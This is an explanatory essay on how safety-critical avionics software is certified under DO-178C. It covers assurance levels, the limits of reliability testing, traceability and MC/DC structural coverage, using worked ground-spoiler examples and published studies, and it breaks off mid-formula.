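# Structural Testing and Explanation as Assurance Evidence for Safety-Critical Software

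## What must be shown before software may fly?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. In a modern airliner, such software moves the control surfaces, regulates the engines and draws the displays from which the pilots read height and speed. Before an aircraft type enters service, its maker must convince an aviation authority that this software is acceptably safe, using test results, analyses, review records and other support, together called assurance evidence. For ordinary code, much of this evidence concerns the code itself. Engineers record which code and tests correspond to each requirement (traceability) and measure how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised (structural coverage). A neural network also runs on code, but that code specifies almost none of the network's behavior, and some engineers have proposed using explanations of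 the network as evidence instead. Whether that could work depends on what the older evidence was meant to show.

### From the severity of a failure to a level

Before considering the software, safety engineers list the ways in which each of the aeroplane's functions could fail and work out what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts these failures into five classes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current advisory circular on the subject for large aeroplanes. A failure with no safety effect causes inconvenience at most. A minor failure slightly increases the crew's workload, and a major one significantly reduces safety margins. A hazardous failure may overload the crew so much that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately, or it may kill or seriously injure a small number of other people. A catastrophic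 failure causes multiple deaths, which the FAA defines as two or more, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

Failures with worse effects must be rarer. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects one during the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of that type. This corresponds to an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. No single failure must be able to cause a catastrophe.

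The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the usual reasoning behind the figure. If society will accept one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million flight hours, and a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause one, then each condition may cause no more than one accident in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a system which just meets this limit has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

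The class of the worst failure a program could contribute to also determines its assurance level, a grade from A to E. That level determines how many objectives the developer must meet under DO-178C, the guidance document for airborne software.

| Worst effect | Allowed probability of the failure, per flight hour | Assurance level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
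| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | about 10⁻³ or less (a reference value only) | D | 26 |
| None | no requirement | E | 0 |

The number of objectives rises unevenly between levels. The largest increase is from D to C, where the developer first has to answer for the detailed design and source code as well as for what the finished program does. Level A adds only two objectives to level B's, both concerning the structure of the code. LDRA's *DO-178C Certification*, a guide from a company that sells testing tools, explains that only level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) and a check on any machine code that engineers cannot trace back to the source. MC/DC is a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests have exercised the program's logic. The difference between B and A is larger than the count suggests, because level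 A also requires someone other than the author to check more of the work.

The probabilities in the table apply to failures of the aircraft's systems. The software must meet a list of objectives rather than a failure rate of its own, because of the arithmetic of testing discussed below.

### What DO-178C is, and what it asks of a developer

RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly wrote DO-178C, called ED-12C in Europe. The standard's first version dates from the early 1980s. DO-178C came out in 2011 after more than six years of committee work, and RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* still lists it as current.

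DO-178C is not law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance with the airworthiness rules. A company that chooses this route should satisfy every objective for its software's level and produce the records that prove it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also allows alternatives. Under its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), an applicant may propose another method, but that method must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for the product in question. A developer who cannot meet the DO-178C objectives, perhaps because the component is a neural network, can therefore propose something else. But the developer must show that it is equivalent,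 which is hard if nobody can say exactly what the original objectives achieve.

A large share of the objectives concern verification, which means checking the product of each development step against that of the step before. Engineers derive software requirements from the system requirements, create a design from the software requirements, and write source code from the design. A compiler then turns the source code into the program that runs on the aircraft's computer. Mistakes can enter at any step. Verification takes three forms. In a review, a person reads a document or a piece of code and judges it, often with a checklist. An analysis is more systematic, and another engineer could repeat it. One example is calculating the longest time a routine could take. In a test, engineers run the code and compare its output with the requirements. Tests range from single routines, through groups of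 routines working together, to the full program on hardware like that in the aircraft. Specialists acting for the authority audit the work at four stages, from the plans to the finished product.

Someone new to the field may wonder why all this is necessary, when one could check that a program almost never fails by running it for long enough and counting the failures.

### Why testing alone cannot reach the target

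Testing every possible case works for simple devices, and the FAA still allows it. For complex systems, the FAA concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states of the system, or impractical, because there are too many tests. For example, a routine that takes two 32-bit numbers and keeps no data between runs has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years.

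The alternative is to run the program on a sample of realistic inputs and infer a failure rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), from NASA's Langley Research Center, examines what this would take. It begins with a difficulty in the idea of a failure rate. Software does not wear out, and a program that handles a given input correctly or incorrectly today will do the same tomorrow. But weather, traffic and pilots produce inputs that nobody can predict in detail, and occasionally one triggers a flaw, so the program's failures appear random from the outside.

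Let p be the probability that the program fails on any one input, and let K be the number of inputs it processes per hour. If p is constant, the probability of running for t hours without a failure is (1 − p)^(Kt). Because p is tiny and the number of inputs is huge, this probability is very nearly e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

Now suppose a program runs on test for t hours and never fails. It may be good enough, or it may be a bad program that had a lucky run. A program whose true failure rate is λ or worse will survive the test with a probability of at most e^(−λt). The tester wants to keep that probability down to some small value α, so that a bad program has little chance of passing. Setting e^(−λt) equal to α and solving for t gives the length of the test:

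t = −ln(α) / λ

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is about 3. With λ at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test must run for 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. If the program fails along the way and the engineers repair it, they have a different program, and strictly speaking the test has to start again.

Butler and Finelli's example is ten times stricter, because they apply the limit of 10⁻⁹ to a ten-hour flight rather than to one hour. At that rate, the expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion, a failure-free run gives even odds that the program will run that long again without failing. A thousand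 failure-free hours therefore give even odds of a thousand more, and even odds of a billion more would require a billion failure-free hours of observation.

One proposed way around this is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli grant that this would work for a slow program. If it took one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days might be enough. But flight control software takes ten or more inputs a second. Computers have become far faster since 1993, so the idea deserves more weight now than it did then. Ten thousand machines, each simulating flight at a hundred times real speed, would get through 3 × 10⁹ hours in about four months. However, the formula assumes that inputs turn up as often as they do in real flight, including the rare combinations that matter most, and that there is a reliable way to judge every output. The result would apply only to the simulator,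 and someone would still have to show, to the same extraordinary standard, that the simulator matches the world.

Another idea is to predict a program's reliability by extending the trend of improvement from past repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In a command and control system they examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less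 than fourfold.

A third proposal borrows from hardware, where engineers install several copies of a part so that the system still works if one fails. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, and each fails once in a million runs, the voting system's failure rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Without independence the calculation is invalid, and someone has to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as the test that voting was meant to avoid.

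### Evidence about how the software was made

Certification therefore relies on evidence about how people built and checked the software. The FAA uses the term development assurance for all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe a possible failure would be, the more rigorous these actions must be. Littlewood and Strigini quote a predecessor of DO-178C, whose committee looked for a way to set numerical limits on software errors but left them out after concluding that no available method gave sufficiently trustworthy results.

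Littlewood and Strigini are not satisfied with this. On their reading, the authorities want a very low probability of failure, cannot confirm it, and so accept a method that does not establish it either. They also calculate how much confidence a development method's past success can justify. If all one knows about a method is that it has succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

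This criticism seems right, since Level A describes effort and scrutiny, not a measured failure rate. The scrutiny is still useful, because each review, analysis and test is a chance to find a mistake that would otherwise fly. Engineers can also reduce the reliability required of the software by designing the larger system to survive a software failure. Littlewood and Strigini mention guidelines for British nuclear plants under which safety assessors could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the formula above, about 30,000 failure-free demands would support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and a laboratory can run that many.

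### Claims, arguments and evidence

If no single measurement is enough, the developer has to combine many pieces of evidence and explain why together they are sufficient. A safety case is a structured argument that does this. A claim is a statement about the system that is meant to be true, such as "the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety". Evidence consists of known facts, such as test results, hazard logs and mathematical proofs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually through smaller claims in between. Most safety cases also contain assumptions, which the reader has to accept without further support. For example, a developer may show that the design has eliminated every hazard on the list, but assume that the list is complete.

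DO-178C does not require a safety case in this form. It lists objectives and describes the records that show compliance, but it mostly doesn't explain why meeting the objectives should make software safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the missing argument level by level in *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA. They found, among other things, that the argument relies on a separate process for system safety and on the quality of the system requirements, and that the reasons connecting evidence to claims were hard to discern. The industry can tolerate this for conventional software because it has decades of practice with the objectives. But it is a problem for a new kind of component, because anyone who wants to replace an objective needs to know which claim it supported.

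### Learned models and their explanations

A neural network is such a component. It is a mathematical function built from layers of simple operations, mostly multiplication and addition, with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are set by a training program rather than by hand. The program runs the network on many examples, such as camera images of runways paired with the aircraft's true position, measures the error in the network's answers, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It repeats this until the answers are good enough. The developer then freezes the weights and installs the network, which computes its output the same way every time, a stage called inference. A frozen network is one example of a learned model, a function whose parameters come from data. (Some systems keep learning in use, but they raise further difficulties and are not covered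 here.) The code that runs the network is short and ordinary, and the same code could recognize handwriting if it were given different weights.

An explanation of a learned model is information a person can understand about how the model produces its outputs. It might be a picture marking the parts of a runway image that most affected the position estimate, or a description of what a group of internal values represents. Engineers might use an explanation during development to look for mistakes, and a pilot might see a simpler one in flight. An explanation can be convincing but false. If the picture highlights the runway but the network relied on the trees beside it, an engineer who trusts the picture is worse off than one who has no picture.

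Traceability and structural coverage give an outsider grounds to believe that the code implements each requirement and contains little that the requirements don't call for. A learned model needs the same assurance, because a network that recognizes runways correctly in every test may still have learned a behavior that no requirement mentions. What evidence could provide this assurance for a learned model, and could an explanation be part of it?

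## How do traceability and structural coverage produce evidence?

For conventional code, the assurance comes from comparing the trace links with the coverage data. A small invented example shows how they work together.

### From an aircraft requirement to a test result

Ground spoilers are panels on top of an airliner's wing. They rise after touchdown and destroy the wing's lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so that the brakes can grip. Spoilers that rise in flight could cause a crash, and spoilers that stay down on landing could let the aircraft run off the end of the runway. Suppose the pilots arm the spoilers before landing and software decides when to raise them. One requirement then leads to the following items:

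| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement S-12 | If the pilots have armed the ground spoilers, the aircraft raises them on landing. |
| High-level requirement H-40 | The software commands the spoilers up when the pilots have armed them and the aircraft is on the ground. |
| Low-level requirement L-113 | Set Deploy to true if Armed is true and either Weight_On_Wheels or Wheels_Turning is true. Otherwise set it to false. |
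| Source code | `Deploy := Armed and (Weight_On_Wheels or Wheels_Turning);` |
| Test case T-207 | Inputs: Armed true, Weight_On_Wheels true, Wheels_Turning false. Expected output: Deploy true. |
| Test result R-207 | Actual output: Deploy true. Pass. |

The high-level requirement describes what the software must do as seen from outside. The low-level requirement is detailed enough that a programmer can write the code from it without further information. In a real project, H-40 might lead to a dozen low-level requirements, and L-113 would certainly need more than one test.

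Each item links to its neighbors in both directions. An engineer who starts at S-12 and follows the links down should arrive at some code and a passed test. If the links stop at L-113, somebody forgot to write the code or to test it. Following the links up from the code reveals routines with no link to any requirement. Nobody asked for these routines, and they may do something on the aircraft that the safety engineers never considered.

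Some requirements properly have no parent. The designer might decide, for example, that the software should ignore the wheel-speed sensor for half a second after power-up, while its readings settle. Nothing in H-40 leads to this. DO-178C calls it a derived requirement, and the developer must record the reason for it and pass it to the safety engineers. Such requirements are hard to avoid. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite the view that any non-trivial program almost always contains structure that nobody could work out from its top-level specification. If the designer never writes the derived requirement down, nobody will write a test for it either. (Their tutorial, a joint work by NASA, the FAA, Boeing and Rockwell Collins, deals with DO-178B, the previous edition, but DO-178C kept the coverage criteria described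 below and the levels at which they apply.)

The links are also useful after the first release. NASA explains in its software engineering handbook that they let engineers work out which other items a change will affect. If the aircraft maker later wants a different rule for deciding that the aircraft has landed, engineers can follow the links from H-40 to every routine and test that may need to change.

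A trace link only records somebody's judgment that two items correspond. It does not make the code correct, which is why people also review and test it. Links usually lead to a whole routine rather than to each part of it, so a routine can have a good link to L-113 and still contain extra logic.

### Tests first, coverage afterwards

To write T-207, the tester reads L-113, chooses the inputs and works out the right output before running anything, without regard to how the programmer built the routine. Some tests use normal inputs, while robustness tests use abnormal ones, such as a wheel speed outside the sensor's range. The developer must test the high-level requirements at levels A to D and the low-level requirements at levels A to C, and must check that every requirement has suitable tests. All of this comes before anyone measures how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised.

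Testing may not be thorough even when every requirement has a test. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that the requirements may omit some of what the code does, or be too coarse for a tester to identify every behavior from them. Tests written from requirements also cannot confirm that the code has no unintended functions. The same paper quotes a clarification of DO-178B that gives the reasoning behind structural coverage. If the tests show that the code performs every intended function, and the coverage data show that the same tests reached and adequately exercised all of the code, there is greater confidence that it has no unintended functions. This reasoning holds only if someone also compared the behavior of each line of code with the requirement it traces to, rather than just running the line during a test.

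It would be easier to read the code, find the inputs that reach each line, and write tests to match. This is structural testing, which is different from structural coverage. DO-178A, two editions before the current one, required structural testing, but DO-178B dropped the requirement. A tester who starts from the code has no way to discover that the programmer left out a requirement. It is also tempting to treat the code's output as correct. If a programmer accidentally wrote `not Armed` for `Armed`, a tester working from the code could record "spoilers rise when disarmed" as the expected result, and the test would pass.

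### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

A condition is a true-or-false expression that contains no *and*, *or* or *not*, such as Armed, or a comparison such as "altitude is above 2,500 feet". A decision is a complete true-or-false expression made of one or more conditions. These definitions come from DO-178B by way of CAST's *What is a “Decision” in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC)* (2002), a position paper by software specialists from the American, European and Canadian authorities, though not official policy of any of them. The three main coverage criteria are as follows:

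| Criterion | What the tests must do | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement at least once | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Use every entry and exit point of the program, and make every decision come out both true and false | A, B |
| MC/DC | Do everything decision coverage requires, give every condition both values, and show that each condition affects its decision's outcome on its own | A |

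Level D software needs no structural coverage at all.

To apply these to the spoiler routine, let A stand for Armed, B for Weight_On_Wheels and C for Wheels_Turning. The decision is then A and (B or C). A test such as TTF sets A to true, B to true and C to false.

The test TTF alone gives statement coverage, because the routine has only one statement. A routine that always raised the spoilers would pass this test too. Hayhurst and colleagues quote Glenford Myers, who calls statement coverage "so weak that it is generally considered useless" in his well-known testing textbook. Yet it is the only one of these three criteria that applies at level C.

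Decision coverage needs one test for each outcome, so TTF, which gives true, and FTF, which gives false, are enough. If the programmer had forgotten the part in brackets and written `Deploy := Armed`, both tests would still pass, but the spoilers would rise as soon as the pilots armed them in flight. A competent tester would surely write more than these two tests, but if nobody did, decision coverage would not show that any were missing.

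For MC/DC, four of the eight possible input combinations are enough: TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT. They give true, false, false and true. For each condition there is a pair of tests in which that condition changes, the other two stay the same, and the outcome changes:

| Condition | Pair of tests | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A (Armed) | TTF and FTF | true, false |
| B (Weight_On_Wheels) | TTF and TFF | true, false |
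| C (Wheels_Turning) | TFT and TFF | true, false |

The test that would expose `Deploy := Armed` is TFF, in which the pilots have armed the spoilers but the aircraft is still in the air.

Each condition needs a pair of tests, but pairs can share tests. Here TTF and TFF each appear twice, so the three pairs use four tests rather than six. With n conditions, the minimum under this method is n + 1 tests. This can be shown by drawing each test as a dot and each pair as a line joining two dots. There are n lines, and each flips a different condition. The lines can't form a closed loop, because going round it would flip several conditions once each and so couldn't lead back to the starting test. Joining dots with n lines and no loops takes at least n + 1 dots.

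With three conditions, an engineer could run all eight combinations, but the number doubles with each added condition. Hayhurst and colleagues report a 1995 count of the logic expressions in five airborne units from level A systems. About 81% of the roughly 20,000 expressions had only one condition, and fewer than 300 had six or more, but two had at least 36. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or about 22 years at a hundred tests per second, while MC/DC might need as few as 37 tests.

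### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

In each pair above, only one condition changes. This is called unique-cause MC/DC, and it is how DO-178B defines the criterion. Anyone can check it without analyzing the logic, because only the changed condition can explain the change in outcome.

Masking MC/DC allows other conditions to change if, given the decision's logic, they could not have affected the outcome. Suppose a tester had run FTT instead of FTF. No other test in the set differs from FTT in A alone, so the set now fails unique-cause MC/DC. But TTF and FTT still show the effect of A. Although C also changed, B was true in both tests, so "B or C" was true both times and only A can have changed the result. Tests already written from the requirements are more likely to satisfy masking MC/DC than unique-cause MC/DC, but masking requires analyzing each decision's logic.

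Sometimes masking is the only practical option. A programmer could have written the same rule as (A and B) or (A and C). DO-178B treats each appearance of A as a separate condition, so unique-cause MC/DC would require changing one A while holding the other fixed, which is impossible. Masking MC/DC doesn't require this, but the original four tests are no longer enough. The only one with A false is FTF, where C is also false, so the tests don't show that the second A has any effect. Replacing FTF with FTT fixes this. Two programs that behave identically can therefore need different tests because they are written differently, and engineers who calculate coverage from the requirements alone will miss the difference.

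Masking MC/DC can need fewer tests than unique-cause MC/DC, although Hayhurst and colleagues write that in general the two need the same number. For the decision (A or B) and (C or D), unique-cause needs five tests by the argument about dots and lines, but masking needs only four, such as FFTF, FTFT, TFFF and TFTF. The difference rarely matters in practice, because the purpose is to check whether existing tests are adequate, not to find the smallest set.

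The authorities' specialists who met in February 2001 agreed that masking should be acceptable for level A. In *MC/DC coverage assumptions*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Daniels (2018) quotes a later definition that explicitly allows it. Under this definition, engineers need to hold fixed only those other conditions that could affect the outcome.

### Which expressions count, and who does the counting

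The CAST paper recommends applying decision coverage and MC/DC to every true-or-false expression, wherever it appears. Many software engineers outside aviation assume that a decision is a branch, meaning a point such as an "if" statement where the program chooses between two paths. Under that definition, the spoiler routine contains no decision, because it only calculates a value and stores it. CAST rejects the definition because a programmer could move all the complicated logic out of the "if" statements and into lines that calculate values, leaving hardly anything for MC/DC to apply to.

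This does not entirely remove the effect of how a programmer arranges the code. Suppose the routine first calculates `On_Ground := B or C` and then `Deploy := A and On_Ground`. Hayhurst and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that three tests can satisfy MC/DC for each line separately. For the spoilers, these could be TTF, FFT and TFF. Both calculations receive every input they need, but the wheels turn only in FFT, when the spoilers are disarmed, so no test shows that turning wheels can raise the spoilers. If the whole rule were on one line, the same three tests would not satisfy MC/DC.

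A coverage tool usually inserts probes into the program, which are extra instructions that record which statements ran and what values the conditions took. The probes change the program, so engineers generally run the same tests with and without them and compare the results. The probes also use time and memory, which can disrupt a routine with tight timing. Some tools monitor the processor instead, but modern processors fetch instructions in advance and may never run them, so these tools can count instructions that didn't run.

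A tool that overlooks a gap gives the developer false assurance. If nobody checks the tool's output by other means, DO-178C requires tool qualification, which is evidence that the tool is reliable enough for the job. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007), an investigation for the FAA, identified 31 coverage tools on the market, ran a trial set of checks on three of them, and found anomalies in all three. The trial was small, but the result is plausible given how much engineers disagreed about the definitions. CAST had already noticed that tool makers, many of them used to testing outside aviation, tended to be inconsistent about what counts as a decision.

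### What a gap can mean

Now suppose that the spoiler routine actually reads:

`Deploy := Armed and (Weight_On_Wheels or Wheels_Turning) and not Maint_Mode;`

No requirement mentions Maint_Mode. If D stands for Maint_Mode, the decision is A and (B or C) and not D. The trace links look complete because L-113 and this routine link to each other. A reviewer should notice the extra condition, but might not. Testers have no reason to set D, so it stays at its normal value, false, in every test. The original tests become TTFF, FTFF, TFFF and TFTF, and they all pass. Statement and decision coverage are complete, so the coverage report for this routine would show no gaps at level B. It would show a gap at level A, because D was never true and no pair of tests shows its effect.

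To close the gap, an engineer needs a test in which D and the rest of the expression are both true, such as TTFT. The code returns false for this test. A tester working from the code would write "false" as the expected output, see the test pass, and report full MC/DC with the extra condition still there. A tester working from L-113 would expect true, because the pilots have armed the spoilers and the aircraft has weight on its wheels. The test would then fail, and somebody would have to find out why D is in the code. So coverage analysis helps to find unintended functions only if engineers go back to the requirements when they find a gap.

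Hayhurst and colleagues list four possible reasons why tests did not exercise some code. The most harmless is a missing test. The code implements a requirement that the tests do not fully cover, so the developer adds a test based on that requirement. A missing test cannot explain Maint_Mode, because no requirement mentions it.

Another possible cause is a missing requirement. Perhaps the programmer knew that rising spoilers could injure a mechanic working on the wing and blocked them during maintenance. If so, the function is wanted, and the developer must add the requirement, link it to the code and test it. The safety engineers must then consider what happens if Maint_Mode is true by mistake during a landing, when the spoilers would stay down. This analysis is far more valuable than the additional test, because nobody could have assessed the danger while the condition existed only in the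 code.

Dead code can never run and is in the program because of a development mistake. Developers remove it, work out what else the removal affects, and repeat the relevant tests. The condition "and not Maint_Mode" is not strictly dead, because the computer evaluates it on every pass. DO-178C therefore uses a wider term, extraneous code, for code that traces to no requirement, whether or not it can run. If the condition were left over from a laboratory test rig, the programmer would delete it and the testers would rerun the tests.

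Finally, the code may be deactivated, meaning that it is in the program on purpose but is not supposed to run in this aircraft, perhaps because the same program serves several models. Deactivated code may stay in the program. If no aircraft should ever run it, the developer must show by analysis and testing that it cannot run by accident. If some configurations use it, the developer must test it in those configurations. In the spoiler example, Maint_Mode might belong to another model, and the developer would have to show that nothing on this aircraft can set it to true.

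The code may also be wrong. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example in which the requirement is A and (B xor C), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. The programmer types B instead of A, so the code reads B and (B xor C). The faulty code passes all four requirements-based tests (FFT, TFF, TTF and TTT). These tests would satisfy MC/DC on correct code, but they don't on the faulty code because they never exercise the xor properly with B false. An engineer who returns to the requirement to fill the gap might try TFT, which exposes the fault because the requirement gives true and the code gives false.

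### Connections between routines

The criteria so far apply within a single routine, but routines also depend on one another. Data coupling means a component depends on data that it does not control alone. Control coupling means one component influences whether, when or in what order another runs. In LDRA's example, one routine calculates the airspeed and another displays it. The calculation has to run first, or the pilots will see an old value. In the spoiler example, a separate routine might set Wheels_Turning from the sensor readings. Both routines could have full MC/DC when tested separately, but the spoilers could still rise late if the routines run in the wrong order.

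Levels A to C require evidence that the requirements-based tests have exercised these couplings too. Rapita Systems' *Discover Data Coupling & Control Coupling* explains that levels A and B also require independence, meaning that someone other than an item's developer must verify it.

### From source code to object code

A compiler's output, called object code, consists of machine instructions. One source statement may become many instructions, and some instructions may correspond to nothing the programmer wrote, such as a check the compiler adds to stop the program reading beyond the end of a list. Hayhurst and colleagues cite the testing author Boris Beizer's estimate that tests which run every source statement of a logic-heavy program might run 75% or less of its object code.

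At levels B and C, measuring coverage on the source code is enough. At level A, the developer must also find any object code that does not trace directly to the source code and verify that it is correct. This additional verification applies only to the untraceable instructions, though it is often misunderstood as requiring the developer to repeat MC/DC on all of the object code. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* follows this approach for one version of AdaCore's compiler. The study relies on CAST-12, a 2002 position paper that LDRA describes as now defunct, but DO-178C still contains the requirement to verify untraceable code.

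A developer may instead measure coverage directly on the object code, but must then show that the result is equivalent to coverage of the source code, which can be difficult. Many compilers produce code that evaluates one condition at a time and stops as soon as the answer is certain, so each condition becomes a branch. Tests that take every branch both ways do not always satisfy MC/DC. They do for A and (B or C), evaluated in that order. But if the programmer writes (B or C) and A, which means the same thing, the tests TTF, FFT and TFF (still giving the values in the order A, B, C) take every branch both ways, and once again no test shows that turning wheels can raise the spoilers.

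## What does full structural coverage show, and what does it miss?

A report of 100% MC/DC is some evidence that the tests were thorough and that the code has no unintended functions, but it is almost no evidence that the code is correct, because a coverage tool doesn't use the requirements.

### Full coverage of the wrong code

Suppose the programmer forgets about the turning wheels and writes the spoiler routine as:

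`Deploy := Armed and Weight_On_Wheels;`

L-113 still requires A and (B or C), where A is Armed, B is Weight_On_Wheels and C is Wheels_Turning. But the code now contains only A and B, so three tests are enough for MC/DC, and C can be false in all of them:

| Test | Output required by L-113 | Output of the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true |
| FTF | false | false |
| TFF | false | false |

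TTF and FTF show the effect of A, while TTF and TFF show the effect of B. Every test passes and coverage is complete, but this routine keeps the spoilers down if the aircraft lands so lightly that its wheels spin up before its weight settles on them. TFT would expose the mistake. A tester working carefully from L-113 would write that test, and a reviewer checking the tests against L-113 should notice if it were missing. The coverage report doesn't help either of them, because it covers only the conditions that are in the code.

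In the Maint_Mode case, by contrast, the code contained a condition that no requirement mentioned, and MC/DC revealed it. Coverage compares the tests with the code that exists, so it is much better at revealing additions than omissions.

Full structural coverage can also miss faults in code that is present. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) describes a satellite program in which a limit on rotation speed was set to 1.7453 instead of 0.0017453. Tests can make a comparison with the limit come out both true and false whichever number is in the code, so full MC/DC is possible with a limit a thousand times too high. In the same program, an out-of-range value in a time counter could turn negative when the code converted it to another number format, which made the satellite change mode before the required delay had passed. No requirement called for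 this behavior, but a coverage tool could not report it because it had no statement or condition of its own. Ordinary functional tests found both faults. Coverage therefore supports the claim about unintended functions only for functions that show up in the code's structure.

### The HETE-2 satellite

The satellite was HETE-2, which MIT was building for NASA to study gamma-ray bursts. About 6,000 lines of C controlled where it pointed. Dupuy and Leveson followed the same order as DO-178C. They ran functional tests on each of the software's ten modes in a simulator, measured the coverage, and then wrote more tests to fill the gaps.

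Most of the gaps were in code that handled errors. The functional tests had never included a failed sensor, an impossible mode number or a clock that jumped backwards. Most of the added tests passed, but one crashed the program because, after a bad magnetometer reading, it used a memory address that nobody had set. Another fault made the software discard the readings from all the sun sensors if one of them reported an error, which was reasonable during a brief communication failure but not if a sensor had failed permanently.

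The most interesting fault was in how the software recorded the state of the solar panels. An early version used 1 for deployed and 0 for stowed. The engineers later gave each of the four panels its own bit, so the value for "all deployed" became 15, but several parts of the code still checked for 1. Once the panels were deployed, the software would have used the wrong figures for the satellite's inertia. The right and wrong figures were so similar that the simulated satellite behaved normally and the functional tests passed. The testers found the fault because they could not make the condition evaluate to both true and false.

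Would a weaker criterion have done as well? Dupuy and Leveson say no, but the evidence is thin. They describe one problem that only MC/DC revealed, and it would have caused no damage. Decision coverage would have been enough to reveal the solar panel fault, although they point out that this depended on the programmer having used "or" instead of "and". Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. MC/DC was not much harder to reach than decision coverage, because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition. (The programmers had used nested "if" statements instead, which are easy to get wrong, and the functional tests found a fault in one set of them.)

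This is one program, and nobody spent the same 40% on further functional tests for comparison. A tester who had thought of simulating failed sensors would have found some of these faults without a coverage tool, but these testers didn't think of it until they saw the gaps in coverage. The gaps also showed that the specification omitted several features of the code, including its checks on sensor errors, the clock and the supply voltage. Preventing such omissions may be an important benefit of the DO-178C rule that tests come from requirements. A developer who must reach MC/DC with such tests has a strong reason to write requirements as detailed as the logic.

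### Coverage and the number of tests

Most other research is about whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. The largest early study was *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, from the developers' own tests for five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They measured each suite's effectiveness with mutation testing, in which a tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a reversed comparison. The more of these faulty copies a suite detects, the better it is assumed to be at finding real faults.

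Across test suites of all sizes, Inozemtseva and Holmes found a rank correlation of between 0.79 and 0.95 between coverage and the share of faulty copies detected, where 1 would mean that the two put the suites in the same order. Some of this correlation was due to size, because larger suites have more coverage and also find more faults. Among suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For one program it fell from above 0.8 to about zero, and for another from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suite. The results were similar for statement coverage, decision coverage and a more demanding criterion. They concluded that the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B may raise costs without necessarily improving quality.

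Their data don't really support that conclusion. Their demanding criterion was modified condition coverage, not MC/DC. Modified condition coverage requires every combination of conditions, and even the complete suites reached only 9% to 70% of it. The random suites rarely had high coverage of any kind, whereas a level A developer must account for every gap. Some earlier studies found that coverage helps only when it is close to 100%, and Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that they could have missed such an effect.

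Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, object to holding test suite size constant when studying coverage. Developers write tests to exercise some behavior, not to reach a set number of tests, so coverage and suite size rise together. If coverage works by prompting people to write more useful tests, holding the number of tests constant removes part of the effect under study.

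They also identify a statistical problem that arises when researchers record only whether a suite detects one particular fault. Suppose that a proportion p of the suites detect it. If coverage follows a normal distribution, its correlation with detection cannot exceed

r = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

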